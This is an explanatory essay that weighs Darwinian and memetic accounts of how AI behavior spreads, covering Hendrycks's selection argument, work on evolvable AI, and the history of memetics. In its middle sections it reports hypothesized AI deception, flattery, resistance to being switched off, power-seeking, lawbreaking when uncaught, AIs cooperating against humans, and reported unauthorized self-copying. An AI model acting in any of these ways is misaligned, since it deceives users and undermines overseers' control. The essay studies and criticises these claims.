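# Objections to Darwinian and Memetic Accounts of How AI Behavior Spreads

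## What Darwinian and memetic accounts of AI claim

Darwinian accounts of artificial intelligence explain changes in the behavior of AI systems by natural selection. AI systems differ, some leave more copies or successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors, so the population shifts over time toward the kinds that leave the most. Memetic accounts apply the same reasoning to smaller things that pass between people and machines, such as a phrase, a manner of speaking or a set of instructions. Many proponents intend these accounts as a warning, because the behavior that spreads best may be behavior that nobody wanted.

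Darwinian accounts of machines are nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, trace them to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, a prominent recent defender, argued in 2023 that competition will favor selfish and power-hungry systems. Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper to rebut him. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry answered in the same journal that they had overstated how close the danger is. That July Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stood by the warning and called for regulation before the risk becomes obvious.

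### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. The model's weights are numbers that help determine its output for a given input, according to a definition quoted by the American telecommunications agency NTIA. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. This is expensive, so developers often start with weights that somebody else has already trained and train them a little further on a smaller set of examples. This second step, called fine-tuning, raises the probability that the model gives to answers like those in the examples. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, treat fine-tuning as the event that makes one model the parent of another.

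A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model how to behave. Changing it does not change the model's weights.

A persona is a recognizable character that a model adopts, with its own manner, claims and aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during initial training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant whom users meet. A model generation is one release in a company's series, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. A new generation may start from the previous one's weights or be trained from scratch.

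### Three conditions, and no mention of a selector

Most versions of the Darwinian argument rest on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out half a century ago. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its kind. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives them, they are:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in build, workings or behavior.
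2. Differential fitness: members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. In 1985 Lewontin restated the heredity condition more simply, as the resemblance of offspring to their parents. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a philosophy chapter that quotes the restatement, interprets it as a conditional claim that if the conditions hold for a trait, we should expect that trait to evolve. Whether they hold for chatbots is then a question of fact.

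An experiment that Lewontin describes shows how little natural selection requires. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, which produced variants. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled once a minute, so the variant had no advantage.

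Lewontin's conditions do not specify what does the selecting. In that test tube, the experimenters added the substance, the enzyme did the copying, and the structure of the molecules affected which were copied more. The conditions hold whichever of these is called the selector. Lewontin also requires no particular mechanism of inheritance and says that a cultural one would do. His conditions apply regardless of why one kind outbreeds another, so two strains of bacteria with plenty of food meet them if one divides faster.

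Selection in the minimal sense requires only that variants differ, that the differences affect how many copies or successors each variant leaves, and that the successors inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich argue that technology can meet these conditions even when intelligent people produce every variant on purpose and decide which ones to keep. Minimal selection occurs both when a breeder lets only gentle dogs have puppies and when a hard winter kills the dogs with thin coats. Only the winter is an example of blind selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses which variants to copy. Müller and colleagues draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open surroundings.

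### Replicators and memes

Unlike Lewontin, who began with populations, the zoologist Richard Dawkins began with what passes from one generation to the next. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argued that all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities, or replicators, and that DNA is merely the one that prevails on this planet. A replicator in this sense is anything whose structure is copied, whether by cells, people or machines, and whose properties affect how often it is copied.

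Dawkins thought that human culture had produced a new kind of replicator, a unit of culture he called the meme. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. A tune spreads as people hear it and whistle it, and one could gauge its success by counting the people who whistle it. Successful memes, like successful genes, should last, multiply quickly and change little when copied.

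Dawkins admitted that his argument was weak on copying fidelity, because scientists usually alter the ideas they pass on, as he had done with those of his colleague Robert Trivers. He also saw that nobody could say in general how large a meme is, since a symphony might be one meme or several hundred. He decided to count as one meme any part distinctive enough for people to take out and repeat, such as the phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony that a radio station used as its call sign. He warned that talk of genes or memes "trying" to spread is figurative.

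Lewontin requires offspring to resemble their parents, by whatever route. Dawkins has the stricter requirement that somebody or something must copy an identifiable thing. The case for memes can therefore fail even if the case for selection holds.

### What there is to copy

Several things in AI could count as what is copied, so people arguing about whether "AI" evolves may have different ones in mind.

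| Unit | What a copy would be | What its parent would be |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A duplicate of the file, or a fine-tuned or compressed version | The model whose weights the developer started from |
| Prompt | The same instructions in another system, perhaps with edits | The prompt that someone pasted or rewrote |
| Persona | The same character in another conversation or another model | The conversation, description or transcript that evoked it |
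| Training text | A passage in a later model's training data, or new text in the same style | The earlier document, or the model that wrote it |
| Product line | The next release, on the same broad design | The release before it |

Weights fit the biological picture best, because developers often record a model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, which store the same model with less precise numbers so that it takes less computing power to run. The match with biology is still imperfect. Some models have several parents, because developers can merge weights. Models fine-tuned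 from the same parent also resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, although the comparison used the models' accompanying descriptions rather than their weights.

Models can also inherit unwanted traits through these trees. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) work better on a fine-tuned model if they were built against its base model rather than an unrelated model.

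The psychologist Susan Blackmore, a leading defender of memetics, distinguishes copying the instructions for making a thing from copying the thing itself. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2018) compares a factory that makes every DVD of a film from one original with a listener who tries to reproduce a song by ear. Damage to one disc isn't passed on to other discs, but a singer who learns from another singer picks up that singer's mistakes. Duplicating a weights file is like making DVDs from one original. Training a new model on an old model's writing is closer to learning a song by ear, so it probably loses more of the original.

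Personas are harder to classify because one set of weights can produce many characters, and two unrelated models can produce what looks like the same one. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model learns many characters in its initial training, then a prompt that seems to carry a persona into a new model may only call up one it had already learned, in which case it is not obvious that anything was copied.

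A product line can continue even when no weights carry over, because the new release may keep the design, the data and the habits of the people who built the old one. Boudry and Friederich observe that most products descend from earlier products in this way, and that customers determine which lines continue by what they buy. They add that companies also borrow from competitors, so the lines of descent mix.

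### One flattering style, described three ways

In a hypothetical market of twenty chatbots, two open their replies by praising the user, calling a question brilliant or a plan bold. Two years later there are many more chatbots, and three-quarters of them do this.

One can describe the spread of praise among AI assistants as a series of choices by designers. A product team compared two versions, saw that users rated the one with praise higher, and wrote warmth into the system prompt and the fine-tuning examples. Rival teams noticed and did the same. At each step, a person had a reason for the choice and might have decided otherwise.

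One can also describe the spread of flattery as selection among models. Suppose that two of twenty models flatter, and that successors keep their parent's style. Suppose too that developers build the next generation mostly on models with many users, so that each flattering model leaves three successors and every other model leaves one. The next generation then has six flatterers and eighteen other models, which raises the flattering share from 10 percent to 25. Over the following two generations it rises to 50 percent and then 75. This happens whether or not anyone wanted flattery, but it depends on inheritance. If each successor had a one-in-ten chance of flattering, whatever its parent did, the share would stay at about 10 percent however popular the flatterers were.

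In a memetic account, the unit that spreads is the phrase. Users post their chatbot's compliments online, and enthusiasts trade prompts that produce an encouraging tone. Companies then train their next models on text that includes those pages, and the new models write more of the same. A phrase can spread this way between companies that share no weights. It could keep spreading even if the flattering chatbots lost customers, as long as people kept posting what the chatbots wrote.

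All three descriptions could be true at once, but they imply different results when someone intervenes. If the style disappears as soon as the product teams rewrite their instructions, the designers' choices explain most of it. If it instead appears in models whose developers never asked for it, and stops appearing once they remove flattering passages from the training text, that would favor the memetic account. It is also possible that nothing passes between models. Each company may train on ratings from users who like praise, and each model may develop flattery independently.

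### Four objections with different targets

Critics of these accounts press four objections, and it is easy to run them together.

One objection is that memetics is not useful. Critics say that this research program, which tried to explain culture by how some memes are copied more than others, failed as a science, and they see no reason to revive it for machines. They can accept that the phrase "brilliant question" spread from text to text and still deny that calling it a meme explains why. Blackmore argues that whatever people imitate is a meme by definition, so she agrees that the open question is whether the concept is useful.

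The objection from design is that people direct both variation and selection in AI development. Engineers produce new versions because they expect them to work, and managers choose which to release. Boudry and Friederich make this objection but accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They argue that meeting those conditions does not imply selfish AI, because they think that prediction depends on blind selection.

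A different objection is that too little passes from one AI generation to the next, or that developers control what does. This concerns the strength of inheritance, which biologists express as heritability, the extent to which differences between parents predict differences between their offspring in the same trait. In the flattery calculation, the same advantage in users led to a takeover when inheritance was complete and to no change when there was no inheritance.

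The last objection is that these accounts obscure causes and blame. Saying that flattery "won" leaves out the team that released the flattering model. Boudry and Friederich give a comic parallel in which cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing irresistible puppies. They consider this way of talking more misleading than false, because the breeders' wishes already explain the dogs' floppy ears.

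A reader can accept any one of these and reject the rest. Someone who thinks memetics is a dead end may still worry about selection among models, because Lewontin's conditions are enough for that. Even if the design objection succeeds completely, it rules out only blind selection and leaves the minimal kind in place. The inheritance objection would do more damage if it succeeded completely, because without heredity there is no selection of either kind. Someone who accepts the whole Darwinian account of the flattering chatbots can still ask which company decided to sell them.

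## The case that AI systems evolve by natural selection

The best-known version of the case is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if most of their developers wanted otherwise. The argument is mainly about future AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision.

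### Lewontin's conditions, applied to AI

Hendrycks adopts Lewontin's three conditions and calls the heredity condition "retention." He expects variation because an army, a bank and a household will each adapt a general model to their own purposes, and some users will set looser limits than others. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught.

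He thinks retention only requires that each generation copies, learns from or is influenced by earlier ones in any way. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, because developers reuse the network designs, data and training environments that worked before.

Hendrycks uses the history of web browsers to show that products differ in fitness. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft then moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome had gained users, and a competitor had also adopted its design.

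Hendrycks supports all three conditions with the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the population average, w is the number of successors the individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number of successors. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its successors, so the term is zero if successors match their parents exactly.

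For the flattering chatbots described earlier, the average number of successors is 1.2 and the covariance between flattery and number of successors is 0.18. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.15, which is the rise in the share of flattering chatbots from 10 to 25 percent. If successors do not inherit flattery, the equation's second term is −0.15 and cancels the first.

Hendrycks is right that nothing in this formula is specific to biology, but the formula alone doesn't determine which traits will spread. If users left flattering chatbots, the covariance would be negative and flattery would decline by the same arithmetic. The formula also shows why "in any way" is a weak standard for retention. A new model may be partly based on an old one and still differ from it so much that the second term cancels most of the first.

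### From competition to selfish traits

Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that whether AI systems will become more selfish depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Selection in the minimal sense is therefore not enough to support the prediction that they will.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behavior that increases an individual's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so natural selection would disfavor a gene for kindness to all cubs. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in the same sense.

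This definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the definition to AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. An AI could therefore be selfish just by being good at its job. Such a broad definition makes it easier to believe that selection favors selfishness, but makes that conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks needs the narrower claim that selection will favor AIs that deceive people, resist being switched off and seek power.

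He expects this because companies compete with each other, and so do militaries. At first, people check an agent's work carefully. After months without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save money, then give the agent vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Organizations that hold back lose to those that don't. An agent willing to break the law when it won't be caught has more options than one that always obeys it, so it tends to get better results for its owner.

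Hendrycks lists several traits that could help an AI spread in these conditions. One is being useful, or just seeming useful, since people who reward an AI for answers they believe are true will sometimes reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Another is being hard to remove. An agent built into a company's daily operations is more likely to still be running years later than one that is easy to switch off. A third is acquiring influence and resources, which helps an agent achieve almost anything its owner asks for.

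He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor noticed before release. At each step, developers gave up some understanding of how the system worked in exchange for better performance.

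This history shows that people will give up a safety property to get a more capable product, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming selfish in the narrower sense. Nobody preferred AlphaZero because it was opaque, and opacity is different from a tendency to deceive. The browser example is even weaker evidence, since the features that helped Chrome spread, such as blocking pop-ups, were ones users wanted.

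Competition produces the agents Hendrycks fears only if their harmful traits bring in more than they cost. The people choosing between agents must also either fail to notice the harm or feel unable to act on it because their competitors won't. Both requirements are plausible in some markets, but neither follows from the three conditions for natural selection.

### Why evolved altruism might not extend to humans

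Natural selection has also produced much cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would protect people. He discusses reciprocity, kin selection, group selection, and morality and reason, and concludes that such mechanisms "are unlikely to help and may even backfire."

Reciprocity favors helping those who are likely to help in return. It works among humans partly because even selfish people depend on others. Hendrycks expects that AIs will eventually not depend on humans in this way, and an AI that didn't need people would gain nothing by keeping a bargain with them.

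Kin selection favors helping relatives, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. The closest relatives of an AI are other AIs, so kin selection would encourage AIs to cooperate with each other, possibly against humans. Group selection favors groups whose members work well together. Hendrycks thinks that groups of only AIs will eventually outperform groups that include humans, because the humans will be much less capable than the AIs.

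Moral reasoning might also lead an AI to treat people well, but it doesn't guarantee conclusions that are good for humans. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it acceptable that humans "will not remain the crown of creation."

The case against reciprocity and group selection is strongest for AIs that surpass humans at nearly everything and can look after themselves. Until then, humans supply the electricity, the chips and the customers, and AIs that serve them badly risk losing all three. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes giving AIs better motivations, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could remove the competition that drives the process.

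### Cowen's request for a model

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen said he couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own paper so compelling. He complained that Hendrycks offered a series of verbal arguments where a mathematical model was needed. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of suitable models, and that someone who puts the probability of doom above 80 percent ought to build one.

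Cowen named two things the evolutionary account should include. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, and most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for acting in the interest of someone who can't watch everything the agent does. He suggested that such contracts might get the best possible work out of AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk will do less than they should, and if they stop working altogether, people may stop investing in them.

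Hendrycks had a partial answer to the first point, since an AI can please its users by flattering or misleading them. But Cowen's complaint is about magnitudes. As an invented example, suppose that an agent willing to break the law wins 5 percent more business than an honest one, and that owners shut down any agent they catch. If they catch one lawbreaker in ten per generation, the lawbreakers leave 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 successors for every one that the honest agents leave, and their share shrinks. If they catch one in fifty, the figure is 1.029, and the lawbreakers slowly take over. The verbal argument is compatible with both outcomes.

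Formal models now exist, including one in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) that covers several kinds of AI evolution. *Serious Games* proposes analyzing competition between humans and AI as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. These models don't settle the matter, because someone still has to measure how often owners catch bad agents and what they do about it.

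### Evolvable AI

In 2026, Müller and colleagues warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about a more specific kind of system, evolvable AI, which they define as AI "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution." Hendrycks, by contrast, thinks that almost any influence of one generation on the next is enough for natural selection to apply. Someone could therefore reject his broad criterion and still share Müller and colleagues' worry about future AI.

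Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses and Luc Steels is an AI researcher. Their co-author Eörs Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist known for the idea of major transitions, rare events such as the origin of multicellular life that changed what kinds of things could evolve. The three think evolvable AI could be another such transition.

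Müller and colleagues consider danger possible in both the breeder and the ecosystem scenario. They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, which biologists call the phenotype. Tests of behavior can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have about a 99 percent chance of missing the problem. Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability conflict, so a breeder who selects for one may lose some of the other.

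The paper also describes how breeding could give way to an ecosystem scenario. An AI that deceives people and can act on its own gains leverage over them, and it might use that leverage to acquire the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. This could happen whether the deception evolved or came from ordinary training.

As evidence that this could happen soon, they cite experiments in which AI systems have already replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and have copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. Exact copying also provides inheritance without variation, so for an ecosystem to develop, the copies would have to start differing in ways that affected how well they spread.

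#### Precedents from digital evolution

Müller and colleagues also draw on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs. In one of the best known, the ecologist Tom Ray built a virtual world called Tierra, in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Copying errors supplied the variation. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied faster spread first. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by using other programs. Hyperparasites, defenses against parasites, and eventually cooperation emerged later.

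Ray thought it was essential to let the programs evolve freely. He argued that artificial selection can never match the creativity of natural selection when an experimenter decides in advance what counts as success. Without that constraint, he thought, programs will find ways of exploiting each other that no human would have thought of.

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve among programs without anyone designing it. But in the world Ray built, programs were selected only for getting copied, and there were no customers to discontinue a parasitic one. Tierra shows what might happen in an ecosystem scenario, but not how likely commercial AI is to end up in one. Cooperation evolved there too, so the experiment doesn't suggest that exploitation is the only outcome to expect.

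#### Inheriting improvements

Evolvable AI could also change much faster than living things do, at a speed Steels called "deeply alarming." A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained from his work, but an AI could pass on what it had learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls this Lamarckian evolution and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among variants that already exist. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that evolvable AI could improve by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

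Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking in genes from quite different bacteria that are already resistant. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could do something similar by working out what abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides them and adding it to itself.

Faster change is dangerous mainly if humans aren't directing it. A developer who copies a useful skill into the next model also passes on an acquired trait, but can test the result before releasing it. The danger is greater if the AI itself searches for improvements and decides which to keep, because they could then accumulate before anyone checks them.

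#### Danger without human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, although much of the debate about AI risk concerns systems that match or exceed it. This is plausible because viruses have no intelligence and still evolve ways around immune systems and drugs. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper about physical robots that evolve, argued that robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm because of their bodies, and that many simple robots might achieve together what none could alone, as ants do.

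The authors compare the situation with AI to the period before COVID-19, when, they argue, scientists already knew the routes by which such a disease could arise and stricter regulation could have constrained them. They don't mean that AI has already been evolving in the wild, as the virus had in animals before it reached humans. They want humans to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but reply that regulators can't act on them without measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls.

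Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to justify acting now. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle concerns what to do under uncertainty, so invoking it adds no evidence that the harm will occur. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. The agreement is only partly independent, because they cite his paper to support their claim that breeding can go wrong.

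### Selection inside a single designed system

Both versions of the case assume a population of AI systems, but some writers on AI risk argue that even one carefully designed system with no rivals would not be safe from natural selection. Their argument is about fully autonomous AI, meaning a system that could keep itself running and replace its own hardware without human help, which no system can do today.

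Proponents argue that natural selection can act within a single AI, even if an intelligent designer planned every component. Hardware wears out, so an AI that maintains itself has to keep making new parts, which will vary slightly because no manufacturing process is perfect. The software they store will vary too, because the system keeps learning. Some variants will be slightly better than others at getting maintained, copied or rebuilt, and these will become more common. On this view, a single AI is a population of parts subject to selection. Proponents say that anyone who denies this would have to believe that none of an enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

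Proponents expect this evolution to be fatal for humans, because the variants that last will be those whose effects on the world suit the hardware, and conditions that suit hardware needn't suit living things. A designer could include a controller to find and remove harmful variants. Proponents reply that the combined effects of the system's parts would be too complicated for any controller to predict, and that the controller would itself need something to correct its errors.

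Critics answer that computers copy software almost perfectly, and that a system could keep many copies of its central goals and compare them to catch mistakes. Proponents accept that this works for a single corrupted bit, but doubt that it works for a learning system whose behavior changes with its surroundings, because there may be no reference copy that shows the correct behavior.

The argument makes it hard to rule out some selection in such a system, but it doesn't show that the selection would be strong enough to defeat deliberate correction. Proponents have suggested that human extinction would take a few hundred years at most, while one critic guessed that the effect might still be too small to measure when the sun dies. Neither estimate is based on calculating how quickly harmful variants would spread while an intelligent system was trying to remove them.

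## The objection that memetics failed as a science

Selection among AI systems requires only Lewontin's three conditions. Memetic accounts of AI assume more, because they borrow from memetics, which most evolutionary scholars now regard as a failure. Critics say memeticists had thirty years to find something that nobody could explain without memes, and didn't find it. They add that memetics failed for reasons that apply just as well to prompts and personas.

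### From one chapter to a closed journal

Dawkins gave memes a single chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. According to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020), he wrote it to teach readers that natural selection could act on things other than DNA, not to found a science of culture. The idea took about a decade to become famous, helped by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who included it in a popular anthology about the mind.

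In 1999 Blackmore published *The Meme Machine*, which applied memetics to human evolution. She proposed that once our ancestors began to imitate each other, good imitators had an advantage, so genes for bigger brains spread. She explained the origin of language in a similar way. Dawkins wrote the foreword. According to Times Higher Education's *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, he seemed almost startled by how much the theory would explain if she was right. He also reported more than 5,000 mentions of "memetic" on the internet, ten times as many as for academic words like "poststructural."

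Supporters of memetics founded an online *Journal of Memetics* in 1997. Five years later Bruce Edmonds, who became one of its editors and called himself a memetic agnostic, warned that the field had reached a critical point. *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (Edmonds, 2002) asked for one conclusive case study. The study had to identify a physical mechanism, outside people's heads, that copied a pattern accurately many times in a long, unbroken chain. It also had to explain what advantage the successful patterns had and show that the numbers fit the mathematics of population genetics, such as the Price equation.

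Edmonds suggested studying modest subjects, such as nursery rhymes and legal phrases. Parents teach nursery rhymes by rote, and printed versions go back hundreds of years. Lawyers reuse word for word the phrases that have succeeded in court, because a change might invite a new interpretation. He also wanted a theory that predicts when a memetic explanation will do better than an ordinary one, and a simulation in which memetic evolution arises among believable individuals without the programmer building it in.

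The journal published its last issue in 2005 because it lacked good submissions. In a farewell article quoted in New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), Edmonds distinguished a narrow program, which depends on a close analogy between memes and genes, from a broad one, which uses evolutionary methods to model communication and other social processes without needing that analogy. He argued that only the narrow program had failed and that the broad one continued in other journals under other names. He blamed memeticists for trying to explain religion and consciousness before they had any evidence or detailed causal models.

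The field was always small. Edmonds searched the Web of Science database and found only 41 articles from 1986 to 2004 that used the word "memetics." By coincidence, Chvaja also counted 41 original studies in the *Journal of Memetics* over its whole run. By 2020 he could identify only two well-known active memeticists, Blackmore and Dennett. Kate Distin published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005 but confined the word to the references and an appendix in her next book, partly because she thought most readers wouldn't accept it.

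The word "meme" has been more successful than the science of memetics. Aunger, an anthropologist who wrote a book on memes, points out that the biologist E. O. Wilson used "meme" seven times in his book *Consilience* and his own rival term, "culturgen," only once.

### Why a rival theory lasted

Chvaja compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution, a theory that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to develop in the same decade. On this theory, people inherit culture as well as genes, and each affects how the other evolves. The usual example is milk, which most people lose the ability to digest at around age five. A gene that preserves this ability is now more common in regions where people took up cattle farming early, because adults there who could live partly on milk had an advantage.

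Gene-culture theorists started with small mathematical models and then tested them. One model showed that if learners copy people at random, useful habits are unlikely to last. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues therefore argued that natural selection would favor people who copy the successful or the majority. In later laboratory experiments, participants who could see how well others were doing copied the successful ones, and when nobody stood out they copied the most common strategy. Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis used records of how often cultural groups in Papua New Guinea died out to estimate that competition between groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a custom.

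Chvaja thinks memeticists did less of this because of where their theory came from. *The Selfish Gene* popularized the biologist George Williams's argument that natural selection ultimately acts on genes rather than on individuals or groups. Memeticists concluded from it that nothing can evolve by natural selection without discrete units, so they postulated a cultural counterpart of DNA and then tried to find out what it was. Geneticists, by contrast, had studied inheritance for decades before anyone worked out the structure of DNA.

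Most memeticists also insisted that memes can spread without helping the people who hold them survive or have children. Gene-culture theorists accept that this sometimes happens, but memeticists made it their central claim, and it proved hard to test. Researchers can predict where they should find a custom that spreads because it helps its followers in a certain environment, but it is much less clear where to look for one that spreads regardless of its effects on people.

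This explanation attributes the failure to what memeticists chose to work on. Chvaja thinks the core idea was flexible enough that they could have followed the same path as their rivals. He also mentions other possible causes, including the many popular books on memes published without peer review.

### Nobody agreed on the unit

To measure how often a meme spreads, a researcher has to recognize copies of it, but memeticists couldn't agree on what to look for. Distin thought that a meme was information in the brain and that behavior and objects were its effects, as bodies are effects of genes. William Benzon had proposed the reverse, that pots, songs and written words are the memes, and the ideas and emotions behind them are the effects. Aaron Lynch counted a memory as a meme only if it derived from someone else's memory. By his definition, a person who lived through an earthquake has no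 meme of it, but a person who heard about it on the news does.

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch went further and argued, as Times Higher Education reports, that any division of knowledge into units is arbitrary. What a baker knows about bread, for instance, merges into what she knows about ovens, flour and her customers. If Bloch is right, a better definition of the meme would not help, because culture has no natural boundaries for it to follow.

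Blackmore replies that Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes. When she discusses real cases, she prefers the term memeplexes, meaning groups of memes that people tend to pass on together, which spares her from deciding where one meme ends and the next begins. Biologists tolerate some vagueness too. Williams defined the gene by how it behaves in inheritance and did not fix its length.

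Her reply works for some purposes. Darwin could do without units because pigeon breeders could measure a beak and see that the chicks' beaks resembled it. Gene-culture theorists likewise record what people do, and have said they aren't interested in what cultural traits are made of. In the same way, someone could count the chatbots that open with praise without deciding whether the meme is the word "brilliant," the whole sentence or the attitude behind it.

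Such a count cannot show that the phrase itself has the advantage. If users prefer warm chatbots, "brilliant question" may become common only because warm chatbots happen to use it. The problem of units therefore weakens the claim that phrases or prompts are replicators in Dawkins's sense, but it barely affects the claim that a population of chatbots meets Lewontin's conditions.

### Minds rebuild ideas instead of copying them

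The anthropologists Dan Sperber and Scott Atran argued that people seldom copy ideas. A listener hears some words, guesses what the speaker meant, and fills in the rest from what she already knows and expects. Atran concluded that accurate transmission is the rule in genetics but the exception in culture.

Sperber illustrated this with a chain of people, each of whom looks briefly at the previous person's drawing and tries to reproduce it. If the original is a meaningless scribble, it soon changes beyond recognition. If it is a five-pointed star, the last person will probably draw a good star, because everyone in the chain already knows what a star looks like. Each person recognizes the star and draws one from memory rather than copying the drawing, so when somebody draws a bad star, the next person corrects it.

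Sperber called this process attraction. In cultural attraction, many minds or models tend to transform what they receive toward the same form, so the form recurs without faithful copying. Storytelling may be a more typical case than the star. New Savanna, a blog, gives the example of a storyteller in a society without writing whose audience has heard the story many times. He adjusts it to their reactions and never tells it in the same words twice, yet they recognize it as the same story. Most of them could not tell it well themselves. New Savanna criticizes memeticists for tending to picture communication as sending a message through a tube, which leaves out what the audience and the storyteller contribute.

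An invented example shows why attraction threatens Darwinian explanations. Suppose that anglers tell stories about their catches, and that everyone who retells a story moves the length of the fish halfway toward 50 centimeters, which seems about right for a good catch. One story begins with a fish of 20 centimeters and another with one of 80. After five retellings, the two lengths differ by less than 2 centimeters. Even if people prefer to repeat stories about big fish, that preference soon has almost no difference to act on. In the Price equation, the retellers' changes appear in the second term, which here cancels most of what the first term adds.

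Henrich, Boyd and Richerson accept that people transform what they learn, but they deny that this rules out cultural evolution. One of their arguments is that strong attraction can produce inheritance. Suppose people remember every fish as either 20 or 80 centimeters long, whichever is closer. A story about a 60-centimeter fish quickly becomes a story about an 80-centimeter one and stays that way. If anglers retell long-fish stories 10 percent more often than short-fish stories, the share of long-fish stories will rise from half to more than nine in ten within 25 rounds. Two lasting kinds of story have formed, and one is displacing the other, even though nobody has copied a length accurately.

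Whether Sperber's criticism holds therefore depends on the case. If everyone transforms an idea toward a single form, its popularity reflects the minds that received it, and its history hardly matters. If there are several stable forms, and the form a person adopts depends on the one she heard, there is enough inheritance for selection to work. Researchers have to test which case applies, for example by starting chains of retelling with different versions of an idea and checking whether the differences last.

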